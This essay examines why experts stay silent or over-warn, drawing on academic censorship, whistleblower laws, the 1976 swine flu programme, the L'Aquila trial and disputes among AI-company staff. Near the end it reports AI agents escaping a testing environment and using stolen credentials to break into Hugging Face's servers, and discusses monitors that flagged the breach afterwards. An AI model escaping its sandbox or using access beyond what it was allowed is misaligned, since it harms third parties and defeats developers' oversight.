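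The low rate of discipline is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that out of 1,000 academics, 50 say something controversial and their universities discipline 16 of them. The rate is 1.6% of all academics but 32% of those who spoke. Burgess acknowledges this possibility and thinks some people avoid a real penalty and others an imaginary one. He also accepts that a small chance of losing one's job is worth avoiding, that teaching is riskier than research, and that junior scholars have lost their posts over a few topics. To settle the question, we'd need the rate of punishment among people who said what others held back.

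Academics without tenure censor themselves more than those with it, which suggests that their fear roughly matches the risk they face. For government scientists, that risk can change quickly. Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts* reports that at least two US agencies put staff on leave after they spoke out in summer 2025, and later fired some of them. An analyst who judged her risk by the previous ten years would have underestimated it.

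People may also change their work after a threat that is never carried out. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) whose grants critics had publicly called a waste of money. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew no funding, but about half of the scientists said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics. Four moved to more secure jobs. Kempner surveyed only 82 people and interviewed 30, but they had been through a real controversy. Changing a few words to avoid another one may have been sensible, since the scientists gave up little by doing so, but abandoning whole topics is a bigger loss.

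### Scientists who censor each other

The pressure often comes from colleagues. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. They distinguish hard censorship, in which an authority blocks publication, from soft censorship, which works through ostracism, a damaged reputation or the threat of either. They argue that much of this censorship is done by scientists themselves, to protect their own reputations, a colleague, or groups that a finding might harm.

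A mentor who tells a young researcher that a topic will ruin her career may be trying to help. If Ines's manager gave her the same advice about dam failures, even out of kindness, it would have the same effect as a threat, and she might never learn whether he was right.

Clark and colleagues also explain that censorship is hard to detect because nearly every study has flaws, so a reviewer who dislikes a conclusion can find a respectable reason to reject it, often without noticing his own motive. They cite an experiment in which ethics boards rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men more often than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards cited reasons such as small sample size but applied them inconsistently. The same ambiguity lets researchers whose work is poor believe they were censored. A single rejected draft is therefore weak evidence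 of censorship, but an agency could test for it by sending reviewers matched drafts that differ only in how alarming the conclusion is.

The paper is a review with a research agenda, so it can't establish how often censorship happens. It reports that nearly all US scientists self-censor their empirical beliefs at least somewhat, but this includes everything from being tactful to abandoning research. Several of its many authors work for the free-speech group whose data Burgess uses, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

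### Who exposes corporate fraud, and what it costs them

Records of fraud have one advantage over surveys because they document cases in which somebody spoke up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. Journalists and regulators of particular industries were also important.

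In 82% of cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties. This figure, the most alarming on retaliation, describes a few dozen people at most. Someone who reports a problem quietly and sees it fixed is not in the sample. Names also tend to become public when an employee sues, which people do mainly after a company has treated them badly.

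Rates of retaliation differ so widely mainly because they count different people.

| Rate | Who was counted |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | All US academics surveyed in 2024: disciplined for their research |
| 6.5% | All US federal employees surveyed in 2021: experienced or saw retaliation for whistleblowing |
| About 33% | Federal employees in 2010 whom others had identified as the source of a report: perceived reprisals or threats |
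| 82% | Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds |

For someone deciding whether to speak openly, the third row is probably the best guide, but it omits everyone who stayed silent because they expected the worst. If they were right about their bosses, the rate would have been higher had they spoken.

Frauds that nobody exposed are also missing from the records. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. They based this on the auditor Arthur Andersen, whose former clients came under unusually close scrutiny after its collapse in 2002. Nobody has a comparable estimate for withheld warnings, because there is nothing to uncover when the danger never materialises.

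### Paying people to come forward

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that financial rewards make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where companies do a lot of business with the government, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in ways that could explain part of this large gap.

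In 2010 Congress created a similar programme at the SEC. It pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected when original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. Informants can remain anonymous if they use a lawyer. By September 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one of them. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) found that accounting fraud became less likely at companies newly exposed to the programme, compared with companies where similar state laws already applied.

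Rewards also attract poor tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 people. A dam agency that paid for warnings would need staff to sort through them, and busy staff could overlook a serious one.

The larger obstacle is that the SEC pays only after it has proved a violation and collected the money. A warning that prevents the harm or concerns something legal therefore earns nothing, because there is no penalty to share. An agency could pay for well-argued warnings whether or not the harm occurs, but it would then have to judge their quality in advance. The 2010 law also protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, as the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). An employee who tells only her manager must rely on other laws.

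### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report rule-breaking, but an early warning often concerns something legal, because lawmakers haven't yet dealt with the danger. Carmen Segarra lost her case against the New York Fed partly because the guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation.

US federal employees have somewhat broader protection, because their law also covers disclosures of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The case of Teresa Chambers shows how the law can apply to a forecast of danger. As head of the US Park Police, she told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and monuments safe. The Interior Department fired her in 2004. A federal appeals court said in 2008 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how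 soon it may come and how serious it would be, and that a danger that depends on speculative or improbable conditions doesn't count. The Merit Systems Protection Board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011, about six and a half years after her dismissal.

Ines's 15% chance of a dam breach within two years might well pass that test, but a 1% chance over 30 years might not, even though a cheap precaution against it would be worthwhile. The law is therefore weakest for the unlikely, distant and severe risks that most need an early warning.

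British law covers information that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about breaches of legal obligations, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as meaning more probable than not. If a court applied that reading to Ines's warning, a 15% chance of the dam failing would be too low. She could answer that a chance that high already puts the people living below the dam in danger.

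### What the new AI laws cover

Suppose that Ravi, a tester at an AI company, thinks there is a 10% chance that a model due for release would help terrorists kill hundreds of people with a biological weapon. No law forbids the release. Three sets of rules might protect him.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Would they cover Ravi's warning? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Probably, if assessing such risks is part of his job |
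| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in May 2025, still a bill | Probably, if the company isn't dealing with the danger |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Covers AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Only if he has reason to suspect a breach |

SB 53 protects employees of companies that train the largest AI models if they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. This closes much of the legal gap for Ravi because he doesn't have to allege a crime. But the statute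 doesn't define how probable a "material" risk has to be, so he can't be certain that 10% is enough.

The protection is narrow in other ways. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might have to rely on older laws that protect people who report lawbreaking. Ravi may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but the statute doesn't protect a warning to a newspaper, or a warning to anyone that AI will cause mass unemployment. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which addresses the fear of reporting, and give the person who reported monthly updates, which addresses the sense that reporting is futile. The attorney general doesn't have to publish anonymised summaries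 of reports until 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how many people use the law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes some broken promises violations. If Ravi's company had promised to test for biological risks and skipped the tests, he could report a breach without persuading anyone that 10% was the right number.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties, would protect contractors as well as employees. It covers reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. That includes dangers that break no law, but the wording fits a first warning poorly, because a company that has just learned of a danger hasn't yet failed to respond to it.

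The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach of the law has occurred or is very likely to. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Ravi's company could have been in breach if it had ignored the biological danger. But if it had assessed the danger carefully and put the chance at 0.1%, he would have an honest disagreement with his employer and a weaker claim to protection. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models goes further, because companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

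The directive allows workers to go public in more cases than the California law does. They can do so if the authorities fail to act on a report in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Ravi might qualify just before the release. Six months earlier, there would be more time to fix the model, but he would find it harder to call the danger imminent.

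## When careers reward too much alarm

Legal protection for people like Ravi makes the most sense if experts warn too little. In some jobs, though, experts get more blame for missing a real danger than for raising a false alarm, so those who want to protect their careers do best by warning too much.

Suppose Ines has to certify that a dam is safe to run at full capacity. She puts the chance of a breach at 1%, below the 2% at which a warning is worth its cost. If she refuses to sign and the operator lowers the reservoir, a million customers each lose one euro and never learn whether the precaution was necessary. If she signs and the dam breaks, investigators will find her signature within a day.

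Money and attention can both encourage exaggeration. An agency's budget may grow with the danger it describes, which gives its leaders a reason to exaggerate, but only about dangers they would get money to manage. If a dam breach would expose years of careless inspections, the same leaders would have a reason to play down the risk. Individual experts can get more attention by predicting harm, because a journalist writing about dams is more likely to call an engineer who expects a disaster than one who doesn't.

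An expert can protect herself most easily with a defensive warning, which she gives mainly so that nobody can later say she kept quiet. Ines could add "erosion cannot be excluded" to the report on every dam she inspects. Nobody would spend money because of that sentence, so it could never embarrass her as a false alarm, and she could point to it if any dam failed. The same sentence would be a hedge rather than a defensive warning if she were worried about the dam.

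### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, came down with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February, the CDC's laboratory identified swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it.

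In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed what happened next from official files and interviews. By early March, doctors had found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, all at Fort Dix. Searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no other spread between people.

On 10 March, the CDC's director, David Sencer, met his vaccine advisory committee. Manufacturers had just finished making the next season's vaccine and would soon stop buying the eggs they grew the virus in, so any decision to make more had to come quickly. The committee agreed that manufacturers should produce a swine flu vaccine and that the CDC should plan how to administer it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

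The estimate of the danger then grew as it passed up through the government.

| Date in March 1976 | Who made the estimate | How likely or serious the danger was |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most committee members, privately | 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 | Sencer, in a memo to his superiors | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
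| 24 | President Ford, announcing the programme | "Very real possibility" of an epidemic |

This is the reverse of dilution. The figures in the first row are the least reliable because committee members gave them in interviews after the expected pandemic had not happened, when hindsight would have made a low number seem right.

Fear of being blamed for missing a pandemic clearly influenced the decision. John Seal, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health, recalled that he or a colleague had warned Sencer how it would look if people died after officials had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Mathews said no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that the odds had seemed too low to bother. One White House adviser thought it was impossible to reject Sencer's memo because the memo would leak, and called it "a gun to our head".

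People with doubts kept quiet, much as worried people do in other institutions. Ford asked a room of experts to raise their hands if they supported vaccinating the whole country, and all of them did. He then asked for objections and offered to hear any in private, but nobody came forward. One expert later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was certain. Alexander wasn't there because the aide who drew up the list didn't know him, and the officials who knew him left him out. CDC staff told CBS anonymously that the programme was "crazy".

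The evidence for the other career motives is weaker. The CDC under Sencer had been short of money for years, and White House budget examiners suspected that he had invented the threat. But one of his staff remembered thinking there was "nothing in this for CDC except trouble", since a mass vaccination would disrupt the agency's other work and anger people whether or not a pandemic came. Several committee members also hoped to show the country the value of preventive medicine, a hope that reflected both professional interest and sincere belief.

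Some of the experts would probably have made the same decision without any fear for their careers. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of the same study, a committee member describes four possible outcomes. He thought three of them were good for public health, including a programme with no pandemic, and that only a pandemic without a programme did avoidable harm. Anyone who sees no harm in a false alarm will support almost any precaution.

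### Was it over-warning?

The pandemic never came, but that alone doesn't show that Sencer over-warned. Suppose a virus like the one in 1918 would have killed a million Americans, as Mathews wrote. If there was a 2% chance of a pandemic and a 2% chance that it would be that deadly, the expected number of deaths was 400. If both chances were 20%, it was 40,000. Making the vaccine was easy to justify on either estimate, since the whole programme was expected to cost about $135 million.

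Injecting everyone was harder to justify, and the case for it weakened over time. By the summer, there had been no new cases for months, even in the southern hemisphere's winter, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely every week. When Ford asked his senior health official, Theodore Cooper, in July whether anything had changed, Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. He and Sencer considered numerical estimates unscientific and were proud of refusing to give them. They could have lowered an estimate of 10% in March to 1% in July, but because they kept calling the probability "unknown", their advice stayed the same and the programme went ahead.

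Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. The vaccine wasn't to blame, but nine states suspended their programmes for a few days. In November, doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and sometimes fatal illness, among vaccinated people. The government halted the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Early estimates put the risk at one case per 105,000 vaccinations and one death per 2 million, which implies about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

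At that rate, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. That is fewer than the 400 expected deaths from a pandemic in the low estimate for March. But if months without a case had cut the chance of a pandemic from 2% to 0.2%, those expected deaths would have fallen to 40, and the vaccine would have been the greater danger. Officials didn't know about this side effect in March, which was another reason to be careful about giving a new vaccine to everyone.

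Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before using it. CDC staff had rejected this plan because air travellers could spread flu across the country within days, while a vaccine takes two weeks to work. Some sceptical state officials said afterwards that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow. I think waiting was still the better choice by October, but the choice was much less clear in March.

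### Why Sencer lost his job

Joseph Califano became health secretary in January 1977, under a new president. On 4 February, Califano's deputy told Sencer that he would be replaced. The news leaked three days later during a televised meeting about flu vaccine, and viewers saw Califano and Sencer talking quietly by a wall. Many people assumed Califano had sacked him on the spot.

Califano said publicly that Sencer had led the CDC for ten years and that institutions needed fresh leadership. Privately, Califano's team also thought swine flu had made Sencer less effective. New administrations often replace senior officials, and Cooper left too, so the false alarm was probably one cause among several. Califano commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's study, so its account of Sencer warrants some caution. The dismissal ended Sencer's career at the CDC, but he became New York City's health commissioner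 in 1981.

Colleagues' beliefs about why Sencer was dismissed may have mattered more than Califano's real reasons. A leading epidemiologist said that Sencer had been "canned for doing his job". Anyone who agreed would have concluded that a director could lose his post over a false alarm, even though fear of missing a real threat had helped cause this false alarm.

Donald Millar, who had run the programme, and Sencer defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They wrote that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and that the CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with 1918. The claim about 1918 is hard to accept, because the second fact in Sencer's memo was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918–19.

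Richard Krause had just become head of the federal infectious disease institute in 1976. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006), he recalls that critics accused officials of acting too quickly on swine flu and later accused him of dithering over AIDS. This looks like the pattern that Tetlock and Mellers describe, in which criticism for one kind of error makes the other more likely. But Krause doesn't say that the first experience made him more cautious, and AIDS was a new disease that would have confused anyone.

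### The L'Aquila earthquake trial

Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian town of L'Aquila for months when a government commission met there on 31 March 2009. *Distributing epistemic and practical risks* reports that a technician was predicting a large earthquake around the same time. The scientists correctly said that small tremors can't be used to predict a large earthquake, but some people at the meeting went further and reassured the public. On 6 April, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

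In October 2012, a court convicted six scientists and engineers and one official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, as Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*. He convicted them for assessing the risk carelessly and giving people incomplete and falsely reassuring information, though many people believed they had been punished for failing to predict the earthquake. Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013) reports that he accused them of a "media operation" to calm the public.

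The judge also had to decide whether the reassurance had caused any deaths. Relatives testified that some victims used to go outside after a tremor but stayed in bed that night because of what they had heard from the commission. The court didn't hold the defendants responsible for every victim. It excluded, for example, an elderly woman who usually slept near her door during tremors, because her roof fell too quickly for this to have saved her.

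On 10 November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Only his words could be linked to what victims did, according to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*. Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter* reports that the court cleared him over 16 deaths but not over 13 others. Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and his conviction in November 2015, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

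Between the first verdict and the appeal, officials had good reason to fear failing to warn of an earthquake. On 31 January 2013, after a week of tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, Italy's civil protection department warned local mayors that strong shocks were possible. One mayor tweeted that residents should sleep away from home, and thousands of people in the area spent the night in cars or shelters, but no earthquake came. The next day, the department stressed that the mayors had made the decision to evacuate, according to a BBC timeline reprinted by barganews (2013).

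BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013) reports that the department's head called the alarm the "poisoned fruit" of the L'Aquila verdict. His spokeswoman said that if a risk was between zero and 40%, scientists would now "tell us it's 40, even if they think it's closer to zero". This is the clearest description of defensive warning in any of these cases, but it comes from people who had just been criticized for a false alarm and had a reason to blame the court.

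The evacuation also had a precedent. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto Garfagnana tweet Comune uscite di casa scossa non arriva* (2013) reports that scientists gave a similar alert in the same area in January 1985. People left their homes, no earthquake came, and critics accused civil protection of causing a false alarm. One evacuation after the trial therefore can't show that the trial changed anything. A count of alerts before and after October 2012 for tremors of similar strength would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

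The trial could also have led experts to stay silent. According to Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*, international bodies feared that scientists would stop advising governments. The court had punished people for reassuring the public, and an expert can avoid falsely reassuring people either by warning them or by refusing to comment.

### Approving a drug or delaying it

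Drug regulators face a similar imbalance. If a reviewer approves a drug that kills 100 people, journalists can find the victims' families. But if she spends an extra year checking a drug that would have saved 1,000 people, they die of a disease they already had, and their families usually never hear of the drug.

Drug regulators seem to be blamed more for approving bad drugs than for holding up good ones. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US drug regulator, the FDA, said in 1974 that he couldn't find a single case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey became famous for holding up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. She was right about thalidomide, but it is hard to name a reviewer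 who received a medal for approving a good drug early.

Schmidt had an interest in making Congress look unfair, and his remark is evidence of blame, not of how blame affected decisions. A slow review may also be a sensible response to weak data. The imbalance can also shrink when the people harmed by delay can identify themselves and put pressure on officials. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and they protested outside the FDA's headquarters until it made some of the drugs available sooner.

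### How listeners respond to false alarms

Over-warning would do less damage if people kept responding to warnings. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, described in Insurance Journal, 354 students played the role of a company that keeps roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. Some students received advice on when to salt. In one version of the advice, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and in another, 38 of 56 were.

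Students who saw more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, but the false alarm rates differed only slightly, at 68% and 64%. Even at the higher rate, a freeze occurred after 32% of the recommendations, so following them was still worthwhile on average. Telling students the probability of a freeze improved their decisions more than reducing the false alarms did.

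The participants were students playing for small prizes, and icy roads are common enough for people to learn from experience. The CDC's loss of trust after 1976 is closer to a rare disaster. Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that people would accuse the agency of crying wolf when it next proposed something new, but they had no data on whether anyone ignored a later warning.

Listeners may also have good reasons to ignore warnings. Suppose a farmer can open a sluice gate when a flood threatens. Opening it costs him 1, saves his farm 10 and saves the whole valley 100. The valley's flood office should want him to open it whenever the risk is above 1%, but he has reason to do so only above 10%. Both are rational, and they would disagree even if nobody's career were at stake.

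Suppose the office issues 100 warnings, of which 80 concern a 2% risk and 20 concern a 20% risk. On average, floods would follow about 5.6 of them. If every warning sounds the same, the farmer will learn that the risk is usually too low for him to act on and ignore them all, including the 20 he should have acted on. If the office states the probability each time, he can act on those 20, which would cover about four of the expected floods. The office would have to pay him to open the gate for the other 80. It could also regain his attention by warning only of risks of at least 10%, but the managers of a hospital downstream might want to know about the 2% risks.

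### Which way the bias goes

Whether careers reward silence or alarm depends mostly on who can trace an error to whom, and who pays for the precaution.

| Question | Silence is safer when | Alarm is safer when |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets blamed for a miss? | Everyone missed it | One person signed the reassurance |
| Who pays for a false alarm? | Someone powerful, who knows who raised it | Many people, who each lose a little |
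| What happens if the expert does nothing? | No record exists | Something risky needs her approval |
| Who gains from the precaution? | People outside the agency | The agency, through a larger budget |
| What was the last scandal? | A costly false alarm | A deadly miss |

These conditions can change quickly, as they did for Chinese officials in early 2020. After Sencer's memo in March 1976, a missed threat would have been easy to trace to anyone who had rejected the memo's advice. By December, it was easier to identify the patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome than the people whom the vaccine might have protected.

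An expert can also face pressure both to warn and to stay quiet. If her superiors would blame her for a specific warning that proved false and also for saying nothing before a disaster, her safest choice is a vague warning. An agency full of such experts would issue plenty of warnings, but few would be clear enough to act on.

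## Warnings from staff inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies can have career reasons both to stay silent about risks and to warn about them. A researcher who warns about a model may lose a very well-paid job, but one who resigns and warns the public may find journalists and lawmakers willing to listen.

### What an AI researcher can lose

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that "vest", or become the employee's own, over several years. Suppose Ravi, the tester who fears that a new model could help terrorists, was promised $2 million in shares vesting evenly over four years. If the company fires him after one year, he loses the unvested $1.5 million. A warning with a 10% chance of getting him fired at that point costs him $150,000 on average, not counting lost salary.

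Ravi could probably find another job more easily than Ines, because rival companies compete for people with his skills. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined the rival company Anthropic the same month. But the field is small, so a hiring manager would probably know someone who had worked with Ravi, and a reputation for leaking could follow him.

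A new job also wouldn't restore his access to the model he was worried about, or his say in whether to release it. He might keep quiet about one danger to have influence over the next, as advisers do in Morris's model. But that influence may not last. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power but dissolved it after Leike and his co-leader left. It disbanded the team's successor in February 2026, after 16 months.

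Insiders may also find it hard to persuade outsiders. According to Fortune (2024), Miles Brundage, who led another OpenAI safety team until October 2024, said that people often dismissed urgent warnings from the industry as hype. He hoped to be more effective at a nonprofit. He also said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Such limits could make a researcher's public account of the risks milder than their actual view, even if they aren't afraid to speak.

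Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same year, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. This sounds like dilution, but it is one critic's account, given after he left. Comparing researchers' drafts with the published papers would give better evidence.

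### The exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Former employees should be useful for the comparison test because they no longer need a promotion, but they may still have money at stake. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose vested shares, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Under such an agreement, Ravi could leave after four years and still risk losing $2 million by criticising the company.

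The New York Times reported that Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. After the Vox article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would change its paperwork. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

The agreements are unusually good evidence of a career penalty, because the threat was in writing and covered criticism of any kind. They don't show how many warnings the threat prevented, because someone with nothing alarming to report might have signed without hesitation.

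In June 2024, 11 current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted by VentureBeat). They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

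All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, while five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed gave their names. If the six anonymous signers had been chosen at random from these eleven, the chance that they included all four current employees would have been only about 5%. The pattern is consistent with fear of the employer, although current staff might also have wanted to avoid awkwardness with colleagues.

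Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signers gave few details of what had gone wrong. Confidentiality agreements could explain this, or the signers may have been generally uneasy about the company without having a specific danger to report. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

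Former staff became more outspoken over the next year. In January 2025, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, publicly called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble. Fortune reported that twelve former employees later asked a federal judge to hear their argument that OpenAI was betraying its nonprofit mission, and that several of them, including Adler and Kokotajlo, also signed a public letter under their own names. The release from the exit agreements probably helped, but by then many had also had time to establish themselves elsewhere.

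### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies then signed an open letter calling for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

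Signing as one of a thousand is safer than signing as one of thirteen, because a company can't easily fire hundreds of its own researchers. But the breach also gave staff much better evidence that a company could lose control of its agents, and some may have signed because colleagues they respected had. The growth in numbers therefore doesn't show that fear alone had kept people quiet before.

In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned, partly because of the Hugging Face breach, and gave dire public warnings about where AI was heading. Lawmakers took notice, and the researcher later repeated the warnings in testimony. Giving up a well-paid job makes a warning more credible, since most people wouldn't do so over a risk they considered trivial, but it doesn't make the person's estimate of the risk more accurate.

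Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter to Altman in which a group of House Democrats cited The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter.

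If the account is right, the two employees took their alarming view to people who could act rather than censoring themselves, so the failure was mostly the executives'. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests better monitoring might have given OpenAI time to intervene, although it is easier to design a monitor once you know what it needs to catch.

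The executives may have had career concerns too, because missing a release date could have hurt their standing. But they reportedly gave the company's schedule as their reason, and protecting the two employees from retaliation would not have changed the schedule.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Wang had coined the term "pacing".

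The investigation that led to the dismissals reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance but make its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected that staff had given details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats, and found that they had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt.

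The three say that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. In a letter to the company's safety leadership, which they made public on 8 October, and in separate posts, they gave these accounts:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and had investigated the Hugging Face breach with Redwood. He says someone told him that the company was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and says that talking to METR was his job.
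- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to human monitoring. He says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared and never disclosed the company's intellectual property. In his exit call, he was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.
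- Wang was told that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

The former employees said they had not engaged with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their letter urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They also warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

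OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, in a breach of trust. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the letter.

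Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide between these accounts. OpenAI hasn't specified what each person disclosed, and the three are describing conversations that left no written record. The disappearing messages are only modest evidence of a leak. If 90% of leakers and 50% of innocent researchers who talk to outsiders would use them, finding them should raise a 50% suspicion of leaking to about 64%.

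OpenAI had reasons to worry about leaks. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, and notes that this information may have been unrelated to the incidents the company had been slow to disclose. In a separate case that autumn, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The engineer pleaded not guilty.

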